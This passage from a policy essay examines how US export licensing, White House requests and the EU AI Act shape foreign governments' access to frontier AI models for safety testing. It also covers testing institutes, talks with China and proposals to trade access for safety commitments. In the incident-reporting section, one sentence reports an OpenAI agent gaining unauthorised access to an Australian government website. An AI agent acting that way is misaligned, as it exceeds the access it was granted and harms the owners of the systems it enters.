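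The evidence of a government request is better for later models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to keep their new models from British testers until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the British testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, unless American authorities had already finished reviewing it.

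There is a reasonable argument for letting American agencies test first. Testers often receive a version with the safeguards turned off, so each extra organisation that holds it gives attackers another place to steal access. If the first review finds a serious flaw, the developer can fix it while few people know about it. A short wait would do foreign testers little harm if they still got the model before the public did. But Anthropic and OpenAI launched Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. British testers could presumably buy access to the public versions by then, but they had missed the chance to find problems before the launch.

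The argument also depends on how good the American review is. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and was recently told to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others think the closer connection could bring it more money. The June executive order also assigned testing to the National Security Agency, which has far greater resources but is unlikely to publish its findings.

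Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that keeping foreign institutes out weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. The argument is stronger because the American body does not publish its results. If the British cannot test a model either, a hospital or bank in Warsaw can rely only on the developer's claims about what the model can do.

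The restriction did not last. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, who had lobbied Washington for weeks, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked by journalists how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had reported British fears that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. That remains a forecast, and the institute's access in October is evidence against it.

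Export licensing may still have influenced what happened in September, because both developers remembered the June directive. Nobody outside the companies can say how much that mattered, and a company that wants government contracts might have agreed to the White House's request anyway.

### A secret threshold and a published law

The British institute depends on goodwill for access to models, whereas the European Union has a legal right to it. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.

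| | American early access | European access |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order of June 2026, voluntary | AI Act, Articles 91 and 92, binding |
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold | General-purpose models, with systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
| Timing | For 30 days before deployment | Mainly once the model is on the EU market |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

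A developer in Seoul or Toronto can tell from its own records whether it is above the European threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the 2025 American control on model weights. It cannot tell whether it is above the threshold in the voluntary American testing framework. The US government finished that framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and groups from the American left and right asked for its publication.

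American agencies see models earlier, though, and that matters a lot for safety because a developer can still change a model before its release. RUSI points out that the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the phrase. Developers are also reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it can punish them for what it finds. The British institute has no such powers, which may be why it gained access so early. Some British peers want to give it a statutory power to delay launches. That would make its access harder to withdraw, but developers might become as guarded with it as they are with the AI Office.

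An American licence requirement could also conflict with European law. If Commerce again required a licence before any foreign person could use a certain model, the rule would cover AI Office officials seeking to evaluate it under Article 92. A developer with $20 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to $600 million if it refused them access, and American criminal penalties if it gave them access without a licence. The developer could avoid the conflict by withdrawing the model from Europe, because the AI Act mainly applies to models on the EU market. A licence requirement that keeps a model out of Europe therefore probably also removes the AI Office's right to examine it. The AI Office may already have had no right to examine Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations.

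This conflict did not arise in June, because the Commission could not yet enforce these rules. However, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the directive ended the offer within days. The Commission said at the time that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to a Financial Times report that Minval Politika summarised. Chatham House presumed in July that the EU would get the offer back.

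### The network of institutes

The main forum for joint testing is a network founded in San Francisco in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China was not among the founders. The members first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 together. In 2025 they tested models in several languages, as well as AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

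Licensing has had little chance to disrupt this work. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so every member, including Kenya, could download the same file without anyone's consent and compare results. A joint test of a closed American model would need the developer's agreement and, during a control like the one in June, a licence for every foreign participant. Members could still exchange written findings, since Lutnick's letter covered the models and their use. For example, an American tester could have described a bypass to a British colleague but not let the colleague query the model without a licence.

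British and American testers kept working together after the June directive, including on their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But they found it easier to test this Chinese model together than the newest American ones, because Moonshot AI had already released its weights publicly. China's draft licensing rules could make joint testing of future Chinese models harder.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the network as loose and not designed for political action, with the United States a member "on paper". It recommends that members use the network in a crisis to share information about threats and support joint response teams. The change of name and the American body's turn away from "safety" both came before the June directive, so licensing cannot have caused them, although all three may reflect the same shift in Washington towards treating AI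 as a national security matter.

Incident reporting depends less on access to models, because a developer can tell a foreign government what went wrong without letting it use the model. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In June, Anthropic committed to telling the US government about serious bypasses and misuse. Other governments mostly rely on developers to report voluntarily. In 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to information on an Australian government website. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Britain now plans its own procedures for containing such incidents and supporting the people they affect.

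A licence could still hurt incident reporting by discouraging people from looking for flaws. A developer that saw Amazon's report lead to the June controls may let in fewer outside testers, or want their findings to reach the government in a milder form. RUSI found that evaluators will need more access to help developers find bypasses as models become more capable, so a loss of openness would do more harm over time. This harm is plausible but still only predicted. The scoring system that Anthropic and others are drafting might reassure developers that a minor bypass will not bring a shutdown.

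### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation used the meeting to complain about American chip controls, which had been in force for 19 months. The talks then lapsed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments said they would reopen the talks, and in September they announced an AI dialogue.

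BIS issued the data-centre rule less than two months later, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An obvious one would be to suspend the dialogue, as Beijing did with nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But the commerce ministry handles trade, and its threat suggests that relations had worsened, not that a meeting was cancelled. It could take years to establish whether the rule changed what the two sides were willing to discuss, since both governments keep most of such talks private.

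Chinese officials may see a US proposal to limit dangerous training runs as another way to hold their companies back, since the United States also limits their access to chips. American officials can reply that China has agreed to talk only since the controls began, though China's progress in AI over the same years would also explain its interest. Easier licensing would be a valuable thing for Washington to offer in exchange for safety commitments, but offering it would suggest that the controls were never as necessary for security as BIS claims.

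The two licensing systems, China's October draft and the American weights control of 2025, share a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations that officials could discuss. If the governments agreed on how to count those operations, they could at least tell each other which models they were worried about. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom could host emergency channels in case the official talks stall. Singapore would have to host a channel while asking Washington to ease the chip licences that its companies now need.

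### Licence conditions as safety standards

Licensing can also raise safety standards directly. The best evidence is Anthropic's security commitments, which Fried, in *Who Governs the Machine?*, links to the end of the June controls. But this is one case, and Anthropic was already cooperating with American testers, so an informal request might have produced the same repair without cutting off every customer.

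The chip rules have more lasting conditions, which mostly aim to prevent theft and diversion. Preventing theft matters for safety because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The Diffusion Rule would have required data centres in dozens of countries to meet an American security standard for their buildings, staff and networks, but BIS never enforced it. The security terms of the UAE agreement are not public, so other governments cannot copy them and independent experts cannot assess them.

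Customer checks under the November rule are less useful for safety than they appear. At the speed assumed earlier for the 10²⁶ calculation, the 750 or so H100s that trigger the rule would need more than ten years to train a model at that threshold. The check therefore catches Chinese customers well before they rent enough chips to train a frontier model. But a data centre in Johor could rent 100,000 chips to a European start-up that does no safety testing, and the November data-centre control would not require anyone to ask what the start-up was training.

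The closest thing to a safety check was the separate permission that the Diffusion Rule required for very large training runs in middle-group countries. BIS could have used the applications to ask how the developer planned to test the model, though its published concern was where the weights would be stored. A government that wanted licences to make AI safer would ask every large customer about testing, whatever its nationality. If BIS did this, it would be regulating the AI industries of other countries, including allies, and those countries would probably resist unless they had helped write the questions.

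### Access in return for safety commitments

Several proposals would replace this uncertainty with a bargain. Stanford FSI suggests the United States could offer assured access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. An ally might agree to secure its data centres, check who rents them and report serious incidents, and the United States would promise continued access for the ally's testers and selected agencies. At the G7 summit in June, some participants tried to negotiate a scheme for "trusted partners", but the meeting ended without a concrete result.

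Stanford FSI sees three problems with its own proposal. First, many governments no longer trust American assurances, so a promise would mean little to them unless they could retaliate if Washington broke it. Second, Washington would have little reason to make the promise to countries that have nothing it wants. Third, many governments care less about catastrophic risks than about jobs, prices and dependence on foreign suppliers. They might sign safety commitments and then do little to enforce them, and Washington would need inspectors to find out.

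The June directive may have made this last problem worse. Fried describes how the European debate turned to the "kill switch" in American hands instead of the dangers of the models, and France's advisory council on AI called the cut-off "the materialization of the kill switch". Stanford FSI reports a similar reaction elsewhere, but its report drew on a workshop held five days after the letter, when everyone was naturally thinking about dependence. British peers discussed the cut-off the day before that workshop and raised a wider range of concerns. Some asked for a British model, while others asked about red lines for AI systems and whether Anthropic was fixing the bypass.

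A narrower guarantee, covering only testing bodies, would be easier to keep. BIS could write a licence exception for named government institutes and state that a letter like Lutnick's would not override it without notice. A few dozen vetted people at each institute would pose far less risk than millions of foreign customers. The guarantee would also matter more to the institutes than to most buyers. A company that loses an American model can switch to a Chinese one, but testing Kimi K3 would not show an institute what Mythos 5.1 can do.

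The exception would still not require any developer to give the testers access. Anthropic's agreements with the British institute are voluntary, so it could have withheld Mythos 5.1 without any order from Washington. A government that wanted guaranteed access would need both the American exception and its own law, like the EU's. Whenever Washington suspended the exception, that government would face the same conflict as the EU between its own fines and American penalties.

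Britain is trying to give other countries a reason to stay on good terms with it. When the chair of a parliamentary committee said in July that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models, Narayan responded with a plan to build leverage, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Britain would secure enough foreign chips, find more suppliers and then develop a few technologies of its own, including in trust and safety. Its testing institute already gives it leverage because American developers and agencies benefit from the institute's findings. This may explain why Britain regained access within weeks. Kenya belongs to the same network of institutes but has no comparable testing capacity to offer.

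Chatham House proposes that middle powers negotiate with the developers as a group. Together these countries are valuable customers, and companies preparing to go public have reason to avoid a cross-border crisis. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to draw up a single set of principles for frontier AI, but President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. The principles could still help if they committed governments to share test results and warn each other about incidents, neither of which requires an American licence.
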